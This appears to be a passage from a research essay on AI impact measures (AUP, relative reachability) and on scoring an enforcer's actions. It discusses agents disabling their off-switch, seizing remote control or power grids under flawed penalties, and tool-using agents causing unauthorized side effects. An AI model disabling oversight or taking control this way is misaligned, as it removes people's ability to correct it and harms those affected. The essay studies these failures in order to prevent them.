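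The penalty is divided by a scaling term because the size of a reward is arbitrary. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten doesn't change what the agent can do, but it makes the raw penalty ten times as large, and dividing by the scaling term cancels this increase. Turner and colleagues also allow the designer to scale by the penalty for some mild action. The 2018 post had proposed making one paperclip as that action, with a budget that the designer would raise gradually until the agent did something useful.

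Scaling also made the weight λ easier to interpret in the tests. Reaching the goal ended the run, after which the agent could pursue no auxiliary goal. Every Q therefore fell to 0, the penalty equalled the scale, and the agent received 1 − λ for finishing. With λ above 1, it never finished. A designer could start with λ just below 1 and reduce it until the agent began to work, which is safer than starting with a weak penalty and discovering the damage afterwards.

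### Why random goals might protect the right one

Turner and colleagues treat reward design as a repeated process in which designers write a reward, watch what the agent does with it, and correct their mistakes. A correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed what the corrected task depends on. The agent should therefore stay able to pursue the correct goal, even though nobody has specified it yet.

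They answer that abilities tend to rise and fall together. A factory robot that spills paint makes every job that needs a clean floor harder, and one that breaks an expensive machine makes it harder to produce anything that machine makes. If the correct goal is among the many that suffer, an agent that protects a random handful of goals will usually protect the correct one too. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), a doctoral thesis that collects this work, still presents the idea as a hope.

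*Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018) offers a theory of why AUP should work for advanced agents in particular. Energy, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so the choice of auxiliary goals may hardly matter, and the penalty would in effect track the agent's power. The post claims on this basis that AUP is value-agnostic, but concedes that near-term agents would need auxiliary goals related to whatever they should be careful of.

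Some evidence supports the connection between goals. In the grid worlds described below, five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects. Turner and colleagues argue that they would have had to draw an enormous number of goals before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects" if the abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated.

However, the penalty depends heavily on how the designer chooses the goals. In those tests, each goal gave every state of the world its own random number between 0 and 1. For a patient agent in the room with two vases, a goal's value is roughly the highest number among the states the agent can still reach. That value averages 0.8 with both vases intact (four reachable states), 0.67 with one intact (two states), and 0.5 with neither intact (one state), so breaking a vase brings a noticeable penalty. But with ten vases and 1,024 states,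 breaking the first lowers the average only from 0.9990 to 0.9981, because one of the remaining 512 states is nearly always almost as good as the best of the original 1,024. The penalty for the first vase is therefore close to zero and only the last few vases carry a large one, the reverse of the pattern under relative reachability.

Human goals are different, since a person who wants to keep a grandmother's vase will not accept any of five hundred other arrangements of the room. Turner and colleagues also suggest choosing goals less randomly, and speculate that a small sample of "somewhat task-relevant" goals would make an agent cautious when it can only partly observe its world. They imagine training an agent first to handle vases, then to clean and then to make widgets, and using those three skills as auxiliary goals in a more ambitious job. This seems sensible in a factory, but for an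 enforcer that acts on the whole world, someone would have to decide which skills cover everything worth protecting.

### One general form

The two measures are closer relatives than their formulas suggest. Krakovna and colleagues write both as

$$d_{VD}(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_{x} w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

Here x runs over some sources of value, V is how much of x the agent can attain from a given state, w is a weight, and f is a summary function that determines how a difference counts.

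| | Sources of value | Weight | Summary function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Every state, valued by how easily the agent can reach it | 1 divided by the number of states | Losses only |
| AUP | Every auxiliary goal, valued by the most reward the agent can collect | 1 divided by the number of goals | All change |

With the stepwise inaction baseline, V becomes a weighted average over the whole inaction rollout, so a vase that breaks late in the rollout still counts. If the designer gives AUP one auxiliary goal per state, with a reward of 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise, AUP becomes the same as relative reachability except for the summary function.

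Parts of the two measures can be swapped, so relative reachability can be made to count gains and AUP to ignore them. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* combines them by averaging over several learned goals, as AUP does, but penalizing only losses. A practical advantage of AUP is that the agent learns one set of values per goal instead of a reachability for every pair of states. When the two measures have behaved differently in tests, the cause has mostly been the baseline or the summary function.

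### Losses only, or all change

Turner and colleagues argue for penalizing an agent that becomes more capable, even if nobody loses anything when it can do the correct task better, because people must remain able to correct it. Suppose the agent predicts that its operators will switch it off if it does nothing. In that baseline it can achieve nothing, but if it disables the switch, it can achieve a great deal. A measure that counts only losses assigns no penalty to this gain, so the agent has a strong reason to disable the switch.

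When Krakovna and colleagues ran the experiment with the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch under the loss-only versions of both relative reachability and AUP, but not under the versions that count all change. With the starting state as the baseline, none of Krakovna's agents disabled the switch, while Turner's did unless the penalty weight was above 1. The teams used different learning methods and settings, which can affect results in worlds this small. But both found that loss-only scoring with an inaction baseline fails.

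Krakovna and colleagues warn that counting all change can hinder desirable changes more than counting only losses does. Choosing between the two is even harder for an enforcer. Under loss-only scoring, it could take control of every camera and power station on Earth without penalty, provided this only added to what it could do. Counting all change would penalize that heavily, but it would also heavily penalize building the monitoring system that the enforcer needs for its job.

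### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid worlds, each with one side effect to avoid. In Options, the agent can shove a crate into a corner, as in Box. In Damage, it can bump into a person pacing back and forth. In Correction, it can disable its off-switch. In Offset, it can put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, and in Interference, it can stop a pallet on its way to a person. The agent earned 1 for completing its task within 20 steps. A score hidden from the agent subtracted 2 if it caused the side effect.

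By default, the agent had 30 auxiliary goals and a penalty weight of 0.67. It practised for 6,000 episodes, acting at random in the first 4,000. The researchers then ran an ablation study, changing one part of the design at a time to see which parts mattered. The full version planned with a perfect model of the world and used nine-step rollouts, the stepwise inaction baseline and absolute differences.

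| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, full version | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without a model or rollouts | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
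| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Relative reachability fails two tests in the table that AUP passes, because the version tested used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. AUP fails the same tests when it has the same features. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with the stepwise baseline and absolute differences. The table is therefore better evidence about baselines and summary functions than about whether to count states or goals.

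Whether the agent passed also depended on the settings. With a low discount factor, the agent lost reward just for moving, because its prospects depended mostly on what was right next to it. With a small penalty weight, it went back to pushing the crate into the corner. Each world also contained only one side effect, which the researchers already had in mind, so the tests didn't cover situations where an agent can do harm in many ways that nobody has thought of.

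### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0*, a harder test, appeared later in 2019. Its puzzles are based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid come alive or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Simple patterns can grow into chaos, and an agent can disturb a pattern just by walking up to it. Wainwright and Eckersley thought relative reachability and AUP both needed more research before anyone could apply them to worlds with so many changing states.

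In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, which has billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier grid worlds. The agent earned reward for building grey patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. Green cells did not affect its reward, and the side effect score measured how far their final positions differed from where they would have been without the agent.

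The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers trained a neural network to compress what the agent saw into a single number. Increasing that number became the only auxiliary goal. The researchers used it here instead of giving every state its own random number, because the agent would have needed far too much practice to learn such random goals. Over the next million steps the agent learned to increase the network's number, and for the last 3.9 million it practised the real task with the AUP penalty.

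The results varied considerably between tasks. In the easiest building task, which the researchers had used to tune their settings, the agent caused 27.8 per cent as many side effects as an agent with no penalty. In a version with more green cells, it caused 63 per cent as many and earned less reward. When the puzzle also contained sources that kept producing new yellow cells at random, it caused 39 per cent as many and earned 111 per cent of the reward. In the removal task, it caused about 75 per cent as many.

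The researchers also tried a naive penalty that counts how many cells differ from their starting state. It prevented more side effects than AUP in the removal task and in the building task with more green cells, which isn't surprising in worlds where little changes unless the agent changes it. But it also reduced the agent's reward more than AUP did in both tasks, and when new cells kept appearing, the agent usually wandered and earned nothing.

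AUP did better on reward partly because it barely penalizes what the agent can easily undo, such as moving a crate. The paper's appendix bounds this. If the agent can get from one state to another and back in at most k steps each way, and auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, then no auxiliary goal can differ in value between the two states by more than

$$\frac{1 - \gamma^{k}}{1 - \gamma}$$

With the paper's discount factor of 0.97 and k = 3, this penalty is about 2.9, while the penalty for a change the agent can never undo could be as high as 33.3.

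It is much less clear why a single auxiliary goal worked. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns lowers the agent's prospects for a wide range of goals, so almost any one of them can be used to detect the damage. But this doesn't explain why four or eight goals gave worse results than one, when more goals had helped in the small worlds. Not just any random goal was enough, either. When they replaced the trained network with a random formula, the agent's side effects fell by about half in the task with new yellow cells and only slightly in the others. Raising the penalty weight far enough made the agent stop moving.

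SafeLife remains the best evidence that the idea behind AUP can work outside toy worlds. The agent reduced its side effects, in some cases by a large amount, but it could see its surroundings clearly and played only moderately well. An enforcer would not be safe if it eliminated 61 per cent of the harm it would otherwise do to the world.

### Tests since 2024

The literature since 2024 seems to contain no test of either measure in its original form in any environment larger than SafeLife. Newer work mostly borrows the formula or extends the theory. Nayebi adapts AUP for an agent that can't see the whole state of the world, by comparing how well the agent expects to be able to achieve each auxiliary goal before and after it acts. The paper's proofs for this version do not depend on any particular auxiliary goals beyond a working off-switch.

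The closest thing to a new test is in an appendix to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026). Their method uses AUP's formula with scores from AI overseers in place of attainable rewards, and adjusts the penalty weight over time. To show the benefit of this adjustment, they compare their method with AUP at a fixed weight. The agent crosses a 10-by-12 grid inhabited by eight species, which are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. With a fixed weight of 0.2, the agent stood still for up to 33 steps at a time in winter, when there was little to harm, and did more harm in summer than the agent with an adjustable weight. When both agents caused harm in about 22 to 23 per cent of their steps, the fixed-weight agent earned 62 points and the adjustable-weight agent earned 70.

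That is a problem for an enforcer, which would have to use one weight through both quiet decades and sudden emergencies. But the experiment doesn't test the hope about random goals, because each of the eight auxiliary goals was to avoid harming one of the species. The grid is also far smaller than SafeLife. Overman and Bayati add that the original AUP requires the agent to compute the best attainable value for every auxiliary goal, and that it gives no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm.

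Research on side effects has moved to language models that use software tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites relative reachability as background, and observes that researchers have mostly studied these agents' side effects when evaluating finished systems. For example, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorized side effects in 15.2 per cent of runs, and in 12.8 per cent of the runs where the model achieved its goal. The benchmark judged side effects by what the user had authorized, so it needs no measure of reachable states or attainable goals. Its results show that current agents still have the problem these measures were meant to solve, although they are far more capable than any agent in SafeLife.

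### Whose abilities count

Every R and Q in these formulas describes what the agent can do. Reachability is the number of steps the agent would need to reach a state, and attainable utility is the reward the agent could collect. Neither formula has a term for what anyone else can do.

This was a deliberate choice. *Towards a New Impact Measure* considers defining impact by the goals that humanity can attain, but rejects that definition as complicated and reports that using the agent's own abilities as a proxy leads to better behaviour. Turner and colleagues write of their SafeLife agent that they "neither assume nor model the presence of another agent". Others have since called this a limitation, most recently *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which notes that both AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's own options.

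For a household robot, the agent's options are a good proxy for people's options, because neither the robot nor its owner can restore a smashed vase. The proxy fails when the agent and the people around it can do different things. Suppose the enforcer changes the locks on every laboratory in a country and keeps the keys. It can still open any door, so hardly any state has become harder for it to reach, and it can pursue most goals about as well as before. Both measures therefore assign a small penalty, even though the scientists can't get to their work. If the enforcer then hands all the keys to human inspectors and can't get them back, both measures penalize it for losing options, even though nobody is worse off.

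*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) proposed counting other people's prospects instead. In its small grid world, a factory has a single key, so where the agent leaves the key affects whether anyone else can work there. When the agent finishes, it receives extra reward according to how well others could do from the state it leaves behind. In one version, it loses reward if others are worse off than at the start but gains nothing by improving their prospects. The agent's behaviour ranges from self-centred to selfless, depending on how heavily the designer weights other people.

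The agent doesn't have to know who the others are, but it does need a probability distribution over what they might value, which a value-agnostic measure doesn't require. A designer could try to avoid this by assuming random goals for people, as AUP does for the agent. The enforcer would then need to know what each person can do, though not what they want, and it would lose reward for locking the scientists out. But it would have no basis for treating a person's lost ability to build a banned weapon differently from a lost ability to cook dinner.

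## One act of enforcement scored by each measure

The following invented case is small enough to score by hand, which makes the measures easier to compare. A lab is about to finish a forbidden device, and a hospital stands in the same district. Three yes-or-no facts define each outcome: whether the device is finished, whether the lab is running, and whether the hospital is running. There are therefore 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible outcomes. Nobody can repair a cut power line or undo a finished device.

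The enforcer can do nothing, in which case the lab finishes the device before the enforcer can act again. It can cut the lab's power line or the line that supplies the whole district. It can also take remote control of everything in the district, which lets it halt work on the device and switch the lab and the hospital off and on as it likes. Every option except doing nothing stops the breach. Most people would want the enforcer to cut the lab's line, since this doesn't affect the hospital and gives the enforcer no new power over anyone.

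The scores depend on which outcomes the enforcer can still bring about after each choice.

| Choice | Outcomes still reachable | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Device finished, with the lab and the hospital each on or off | 4 |
| Cut the lab's line | No device, lab off, hospital on or off | 2 |
| Cut the district's line | No device, lab off, hospital off | 1 |
| Take remote control | Every outcome | 8 |

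Doing nothing is the baseline. Because this is the enforcer's first act, the inaction and stepwise inaction baselines are the same. Time doesn't matter in the example, so an outcome is either reachable or not.

### Counting outcomes

Relative reachability in its usual form counts only losses. An enforcer that does nothing can reach four outcomes, all of which contain the finished device. After either cut, it can reach none of them, so both cuts score 4/8, or 0.5. Remote control puts nothing out of reach, so it scores 0.

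The absolute version also counts gains. Cutting the lab's line loses four outcomes and gains two, for a score of 6/8, or 0.75. Cutting the district's line loses four and gains one, for 5/8, or 0.625. Remote control loses none and gains four, for 4/8, or 0.5.

The loss-only version therefore adds no penalty for closing the hospital. The absolute version penalizes closing it less than sparing it, because a district with no device and a working hospital isn't reachable from the baseline, so the chance of having one counts as a further change to the world.

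The future-task method scores the enforcer by its chance of being able to do its next task, which is picked at random from the eight outcomes. That chance is 0.5 if the enforcer has done nothing, 0.25 if it has cut the lab's line, 0.125 if it has cut the district's line, and 1 if it has taken control. These numbers separate the two cuts, but they reward a takeover most. Once Krakovna and colleagues add the idle twin, the four numbers become 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5. The twin can't reach any outcome without the device, so adding it removes every task that involves a working hospital and no device, and the hospital no longer affects how the two cuts score.

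Penalizing a drop in empowerment, a cruder measure that Krakovna and colleagues considered, would do better here. Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over the future. In this example, it is the logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes, which is 2 bits after doing nothing, 1 after cutting the lab's line, 0 after cutting the district's line and 3 after taking control. The penalty is therefore 1 bit for cutting the lab's line and 2 bits for cutting the district's, but taking control still goes unpenalized. Krakovna and colleagues were wary of this measure because it ignores which outcomes the agent has swapped for which, so it could miss a broken vase if the agent gained some other option in exchange. That is partly an advantage for an enforcer, whose job is to replace outcomes with the device with outcomes without it.

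### Scoring with random goals

For AUP, suppose that each auxiliary goal gives every outcome its own random number between 0 and 1, as in the first tests of the method. An enforcer pursuing such a goal would bring about the reachable outcome with the highest number. To score a choice, the designer needs the average of the highest of n random numbers, which is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

The reason is that n random points divide the interval from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, and only one of those gaps lies above the highest point. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) bases its definition of an agent's power on averages of this kind, and gives 1/2 for one draw and 2/3 for two. Those are the enforcer's averages after it cuts the district's line and the lab's line, respectively. The average is 4/5 if it does nothing and 8/9 if it takes control.

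Subtracting these averages from one another doesn't give the AUP score. AUP takes the size of the change for each goal separately, so a gain on one goal can't cancel a loss on another. For any two numbers a and b, the gap between them is

$$|a - b| = 2\max(a, b) - a - b$$

Let a be the best the enforcer could do from the baseline and b the best it can do after cutting the lab's line. The baseline offers four outcomes and the cut offers two different ones, so the larger of a and b is the highest of six draws. The score is

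$$2\cdot\tfrac{6}{7} - \tfrac{4}{5} - \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.248$$

Cutting the district's line leaves one outcome, so the larger of the two is the highest of five draws:

$$2\cdot\tfrac{5}{6} - \tfrac{4}{5} - \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.367$$

Remote control keeps all four baseline outcomes and adds four more, so no goal can get worse. The score is 8/9 − 4/5, or about 0.089.

| Measure | Cut the lab's line | Cut the district's line | Take remote control |
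|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, losses only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Relative reachability, all change | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| AUP, independent random goals | 0.248 | 0.367 | 0.089 |

AUP is the only measure in the table that gives the wider cut a larger penalty. It does so because that cut leaves the enforcer with one fewer option, and the score would be the same if the district's line supplied a car wash instead of a hospital. For half of all random goals, closing the hospital makes no difference, because those goals assign a higher value to the outcome with the hospital shut.

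Remote control has the lowest score in every row. All three acts stop the breach and earn the same task reward, so changing the penalty weight doesn't change which one ranks best. If the weight is low enough for the enforcer to act, it chooses remote control and takes over the district.

Even if a real takeover added far more than four outcomes, it couldn't score more than 0.2 under AUP, because it can only raise the enforcer's average attainable value, which is already 0.8 in the baseline and can't exceed 1. Cutting the lab's line scores higher, at 0.248, because it replaces every outcome the enforcer could have reached and so changes its prospects for every goal.

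Without the absolute value, the result would be worse, because the enforcer would be rewarded for taking control. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) ask what an agent should do if its designer will reveal the true goal only later. They prove that the best policy trades off the reward the agent expects now against its average ability to pursue the goals it might be given. In one form, the trade-off becomes a penalty equal to the average ability from the baseline minus the average ability from the actual state. Up to a constant factor, the penalty would be 0.133 for cutting the lab's line and 0.3 for cutting the district's line, while taking control would earn a bonus of 0.089. Turner and colleagues warn that it may be a bad idea for an agent to maximize its own power when it shares its environment with people. With the absolute value,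 gains count as impact, so taking control receives a small penalty instead of a bonus.

### A device that destroys the lab and the hospital

Now suppose the finished device destroys both buildings. Doing nothing leaves one outcome, in which the device exists and neither the lab nor the hospital runs. The two cuts leave the same outcomes as before. Remote control leaves the four outcomes without the device and a fifth in which the enforcer lets the lab finish it.

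Three of the eight outcomes can no longer happen, but dividing by eight keeps the reachability scores comparable with the earlier ones. Dividing by five would raise them all by the same factor. Each cut makes the one baseline outcome unreachable, so both cuts score 1/8 on the loss-only measure. If gains also count, cutting the lab's line changes three outcomes, cutting the district's line changes two, and remote control changes four.

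The AUP scores, by the same formula as before, are 2 · 3/4 − 1/2 − 2/3 for the lab's line, 2 · 2/3 − 1/2 − 1/2 for the district's line, and 5/6 − 1/2 for remote control. All three equal 1/3.

| Measure | Cut the lab's line | Cut the district's line | Take remote control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, losses only | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Relative reachability, all change | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
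| AUP, independent random goals | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The loss-only version still gives the cuts the same penalty and doesn't penalize a takeover. The absolute version now gives the takeover the highest penalty, but it gives the lowest to cutting the district's line, so the enforcer would cut that line and close the hospital. AUP now gives all three options the same penalty, so an enforcer using it would choose whichever was most convenient.

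The signed penalty from the 2022 paper handles the hospital better. Measured against a ruined baseline, cutting the lab's line gets a bonus of 0.167 and cutting the district's line gets none, so the enforcer has a reason to spare the hospital. However, taking control gets a larger bonus than either, at 0.333.

### Adding ten facts that nobody touches

Some of these results might be accidents of having only eight outcomes. We can check this by adding ten yes-or-no facts unrelated to the breach, such as whether each of ten street lamps in another city is lit. None of the enforcer's choices affects the lamps, and it can switch each one on or off afterwards. Every outcome now splits into 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so the enforcer can reach 4,096 outcomes after doing nothing, 2,048 after cutting the lab's line, 1,024 after cutting the district's line and all 8,192 after taking control.

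The reachability scores don't change, because the number of outcomes lost or gained and the total number of outcomes both grow 1,024-fold. The scores leave out the hospital however many facts the designer adds, because every outcome in the baseline contains the device and both cuts make all of those outcomes unreachable.

Under AUP, the order also stays the same, but the scores fall almost to zero. Cutting the lab's line now scores about 0.0004, cutting the district's line 0.0008 and taking control 0.0001. The scores shrink for the same reason as in the room with ten vases.

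The three-way tie in the version with the destructive device, by contrast, was an accident. With the ten lamps, the scores are 0.00081 for cutting the lab's line, 0.00098 for cutting the district's line and 0.00078 for taking remote control, so the takeover again has the lowest score, though only just. In this version, a takeover that added many more outcomes would score higher than cutting the lab's line, because a ruined baseline leaves more room for improvement.

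The real world has far more than ten irrelevant facts, and each one roughly halves the AUP scores. The positions of air molecules are a physical example. According to an answer in the LessWrong discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, random goals would mostly reward particular arrangements of these molecules. The answer suggests that an agent might avoid this if it couldn't perceive the molecules, since states that differed only in their positions would look identical to it. But it adds that some things people find hard to perceive do matter, such as poisonous gas in a room, so designers may not want to limit an agent to human senses. An enforcer that has to find hidden labs would need to perceive far more than people can.

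Tiny scores can be a problem even if their order is right. AUP's usual scaling term would barely change them, because it is close to 1 here. The designer could multiply the penalty weight by a thousand, but the right multiplier depends on how many facts the agent's description of the world contains, which the designer may not know. The agent also has to estimate what it could attain for each goal, and an error of one part in a thousand would be much larger than the difference between the two cuts' scores, though a superintelligence might estimate accurately enough.

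The designer could instead use the paperclip from *Towards a New Impact Measure* as the unit of impact. Suppose that making one permanently settles one of the ten irrelevant facts and changes nothing else, which halves the baseline's 4,096 outcomes. In the version where the device destroys nothing, making a paperclip scores about 0.00024, so cutting the lab's line scores 1.7 paperclips, cutting the district's line scores 3.4, and taking control scores half a paperclip. The post defines its goals over whole histories of actions and observations instead of final outcomes, so its figures would differ. Raising the budget gradually, as the post advises, would be dangerous in this example, because the takeover is the first useful action the budget would allow.

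### What structured goals could change

If an auxiliary goal assigns a separate random number to every outcome, it might give a working hospital a high number with a certain lamp lit and a low one with the lamp out. If the goals instead gave similar numbers to outcomes that share a feature, the enforcer couldn't make up for a closed hospital by rearranging lamps, and irrelevant facts would no longer dilute the score.

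The SafeLife experiments give some support for this. Turner and colleagues had a network describe each scene with 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers and built goals from these numbers, mixing them at random when there was more than one. In most settings, side effects increased as the network used more numbers, probably because the agent learned the more complicated goals less well. Simple structure seems to help, but the network learned which features explain what the agent sees, and nothing ensures that these are the features people care about.

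Relative reachability also has a structured form, which gives partial credit for reaching a similar state. Let the credit be e⁻ᵈ, where d is the number of facts on which the closest reachable outcome differs from the target. Suppose the target is the outcome with the device finished and both buildings running. After doing nothing, the enforcer can reach it exactly, for a credit of 1. After cutting the lab's line, it can get within two facts, for a credit of 0.14, and after cutting the district's line, only within three, for a credit of 0.05. Averaged over all eight outcomes, the loss is 0.374 for the lab's line and 0.443 for the district's line, so the hospital now affects the score. The ten lamps don't change these scores, since the enforcer can still set every lamp to match the target.

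This improvement disappears if the device destroys both buildings. Both cuts then score 0.126 when averaged over the five outcomes that can still happen. The variant gives them different scores only if the average includes the three impossible outcomes, in which a building is still running after the device has destroyed it. The result also depends on how the designer lists the facts. Closing the hospital would carry a larger penalty if each ward were a separate fact, and no penalty if the list left the hospital out.

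Structure doesn't produce a large penalty for a takeover either. Remote control still scores 0 with partial credit, because it puts no outcome further away. Under AUP, a goal that depends only on whether the hospital runs is just as attainable once the enforcer controls the hospital's switch.

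## Letting the enforcement itself through the penalty

Stopping a breach changes the world a great deal, and an impact measure counts that change along with any damage the enforcer does in the process. A useful enforcer needs an arrangement that allows the change from stopping the breach but still discourages the other damage.

### The range of weights that works

Krakovna and colleagues use the penalty weight for this. They preferred a weighted penalty to a prohibition because an agent that must never make its starting state unreachable can't make an omelette, however large the reward. With a penalty, the agent breaks something only if the reward it gains per unit of deviation is higher than the weight. In the earlier example, breaking the vase earned 0.2 per unit and breaking the eggs earned 20, so with any weight between the two, the agent spares the vase and makes the omelette.

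The range is so wide because the agent gains almost nothing by walking into the vase. Enforcement is less forgiving, since collateral damage often makes success a little more likely. Suppose that cutting a lab's power line stops a breach with probability 0.98, and that cutting the whole district's line raises this to 0.995, because the lab may have a hidden connection to a neighbour. Let r be the reward for stopping the breach, d the deviation from cutting the lab's line, and h the extra deviation from closing the district's hospital. The enforcer cuts only the lab's line if

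$$\frac{0.015\,r}{h} < \beta < \frac{0.98\,r}{d}$$

Both limits are proportional to the reward, so a larger reward raises them but can't create a workable range where none exists. Whether one exists depends on how h compares with d. With d at 0.5 and h at 0.1, the weight can lie anywhere between 0.15r and 1.96r. With h at 0.005, the lower limit rises to 3r while the upper limit stays at 1.96r, so no weight makes the enforcer both stop the breach and spare the hospital. The more an act of enforcement scores on the penalty, the larger the side effects the penalty can fail to prevent.

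The same penalty weight also has to suit every breach. If the enforcer earns the same reward each time, a weight low enough to let it dismantle a national weapons programme will make it careless when it seizes a box of smuggled chips. Some experimental evidence suggests that a good weight may not exist. In *SafeLife 1.0*, no single weight was clearly best, and in the navigation task even fairly mild penalties left the agent almost unable to find the exit and made it no safer.

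### Starting strict and loosening

Turner's procedure, which starts with a strict weight and loosens it until the agent does something useful, is safe only under one condition. To derive it, suppose the agent picks the plan with the highest value of

$$u(\text{plan}) - \frac{I(\text{plan})}{R}$$

Here u is how well the plan achieves the task, on a scale from 0 to 1, I is the plan's total impact, and R is an allowance, the inverse of the penalty weight. With a tiny allowance the agent does nothing, and with a huge one it ignores impact. In between, a more ambitious plan b overtakes a more modest plan a once R passes

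$$\frac{I_b - I_a}{u_b - u_a}$$

As the allowance rises, the designer wants an acceptable plan to beat inaction well before any catastrophic plan can. This happens if even the mildest catastrophe has many times the impact of the most impactful acceptable plan. In Turner's example the ratio is ten, and the best acceptable plan is worth at least 0.3 more than the worst. If the highest impact of any acceptable plan is set to 1, the agent prefers the best acceptable plan to anything that does too little to be acceptable once the allowance reaches 1/0.3, or about 3.3. A catastrophe can't beat inaction until the allowance reaches 10, because no plan is worth more than 1. The safe range therefore spans a factor of three, and a designer who starts low enough and doubles the allowance each time will land inside it.

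The margin improves if the worst acceptable plan has some value. If that value is 0.4, a catastrophic plan has to score higher than the acceptable plan, not just higher than inaction, and it can't do so before the allowance reaches (10 − 1)/(1 − 0.4), or 15.

With this procedure, the designer doesn't have to list the agent's possible plans or know how attractive the catastrophic ones are, only to estimate the ratio. But the procedure is only as safe as that estimate, and the designer can't detect a mistake from the agent's early behaviour, since the agent does nothing at every strict setting. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) imagines a designer who spends a million steps loosening the weight while the AI stays idle, and whose next step skips the useful range and lands in the dangerous one. Lindner and colleagues make the same point about any fixed step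 size, and doubling is safer than fixed steps only when there is a gap between the idle and dangerous settings for it to land in.

### Whether enforcement leaves a gap

A tenfold ratio seems plausible for a paperclip-making robot, because the useful plan has tiny effects and the catastrophes have enormous ones. But when a system enforces rules worldwide, even the mildest act that works may incur as large a penalty as a disaster.

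Relative reachability scores can't exceed 1, so if a large but acceptable act scores more than 0.1, no catastrophe can score the required ten times as much. In the lab-and-hospital case, the narrowest cut scored 0.5. AUP did worse in that case, because gradually loosening its allowance would permit the takeover before the cut.

Those scores are for a single act, but a ban has to hold for years. Suppose it lasts twenty years and takes 5,000 small interventions, each with an impact of 1. The stepwise inaction baseline penalizes the enforcer for every intervention, so the plan that people want has a total impact of 5,000, and the mildest catastrophe would have to score 50,000. A takeover, however, happens only once. If seizing the world's power grids scored 1,000 and later interventions then had almost no impact, the total penalty would be about a fifth of that for twenty years of careful policing.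 Discounting reduces the penalty for later interventions, but an enforcer that discounts steeply also cares little about breaches in later years.

The designer could give the enforcer a fresh allowance for each intervention, so that the total never matters. That removes the bias towards one big seizure but allows a gradual one. If the enforcer kept the keys to one more building after each of 5,000 raids, it would hold the keys to 5,000 buildings without ever exceeding its allowance.

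Other proposals avoid a fixed weight. Overman and Bayati raise the weight after harmful outcomes and lower it after harmless ones, which helps only if the first harmful outcome isn't a takeover. Nayebi replaces the weight with a ranking of the agent's goals that puts caution about irreversible impact above ordinary usefulness, so no task reward can justify any impact. This is reassuring for an assistant, but an enforcer with this ranking would let a breach happen if every way of stopping it had more impact than doing nothing.

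Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the agent should ask its designer for feedback, particularly when the penalty conflicts with the task reward. This seems fairly practical for an enforcer, since five thousand interventions in twenty years is about five a week, and a committee could review that many. But the committee would need to understand what a superintelligence was proposing, sometimes within minutes, and would supply its own judgement about which damage matters. The scheme therefore lets the enforcement through by reintroducing human values case by case.

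### Capping the reward

Armstrong and Levinstein also cap the utility the AI can get from its task, but leave the penalty uncapped. They choose a task that lets the AI get close to the cap without much difficulty. Without the cap, the AI would choose a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ at any penalty weight a designer is likely to set. If utility can't exceed 1, the AI never accepts an impact larger than its allowance, whatever it might achieve.

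An enforcer that earns 1 for every day without a breach has no such cap, since its possible reward grows for as long as the ban lasts. Designers could instead score the whole ban from 0 to 1. This would help a lot with a ban that can tolerate some failures, such as one on smuggling chips. Catching 95 per cent of the smugglers would earn 0.95, and the remaining 0.05 wouldn't justify a camera in every home. But if the ban covers a device that could kill everyone, the designers want to prevent even the last fraction of a per cent of breaches. To do that, they must lower the penalty's weight until a tiny gain in safety outweighs the penalty for a large intrusion.

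The number of interventions is a problem here too. If the score is all or nothing, the enforcer has no reason to continue after the first breach it fails to stop. If the score is the fraction of attempts it stops, each of the 5,000 interventions adds only 0.0002, so an intervention with an impact of 1 is worthwhile only at an allowance above 5,000. At that allowance, seizing the power grids, which has an impact of 1,000, incurs a penalty of 0.2, while the maximum score is 1, so the cap doesn't prevent it.

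### Exempting one chosen effect

Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that tuning can work for some tasks, even in principle. News that the AI has done something may influence economic policy and the future of AI development, so there may be no setting that lets the AI act without having a large impact. But they point out that designers can describe the benefit they want much more precisely than the harms they fear. Their remaining proposals exempt only that benefit from the penalty. In each, the AI compares coarse descriptions of two worlds, one in which it runs and one in which nobody managed to switch it on.

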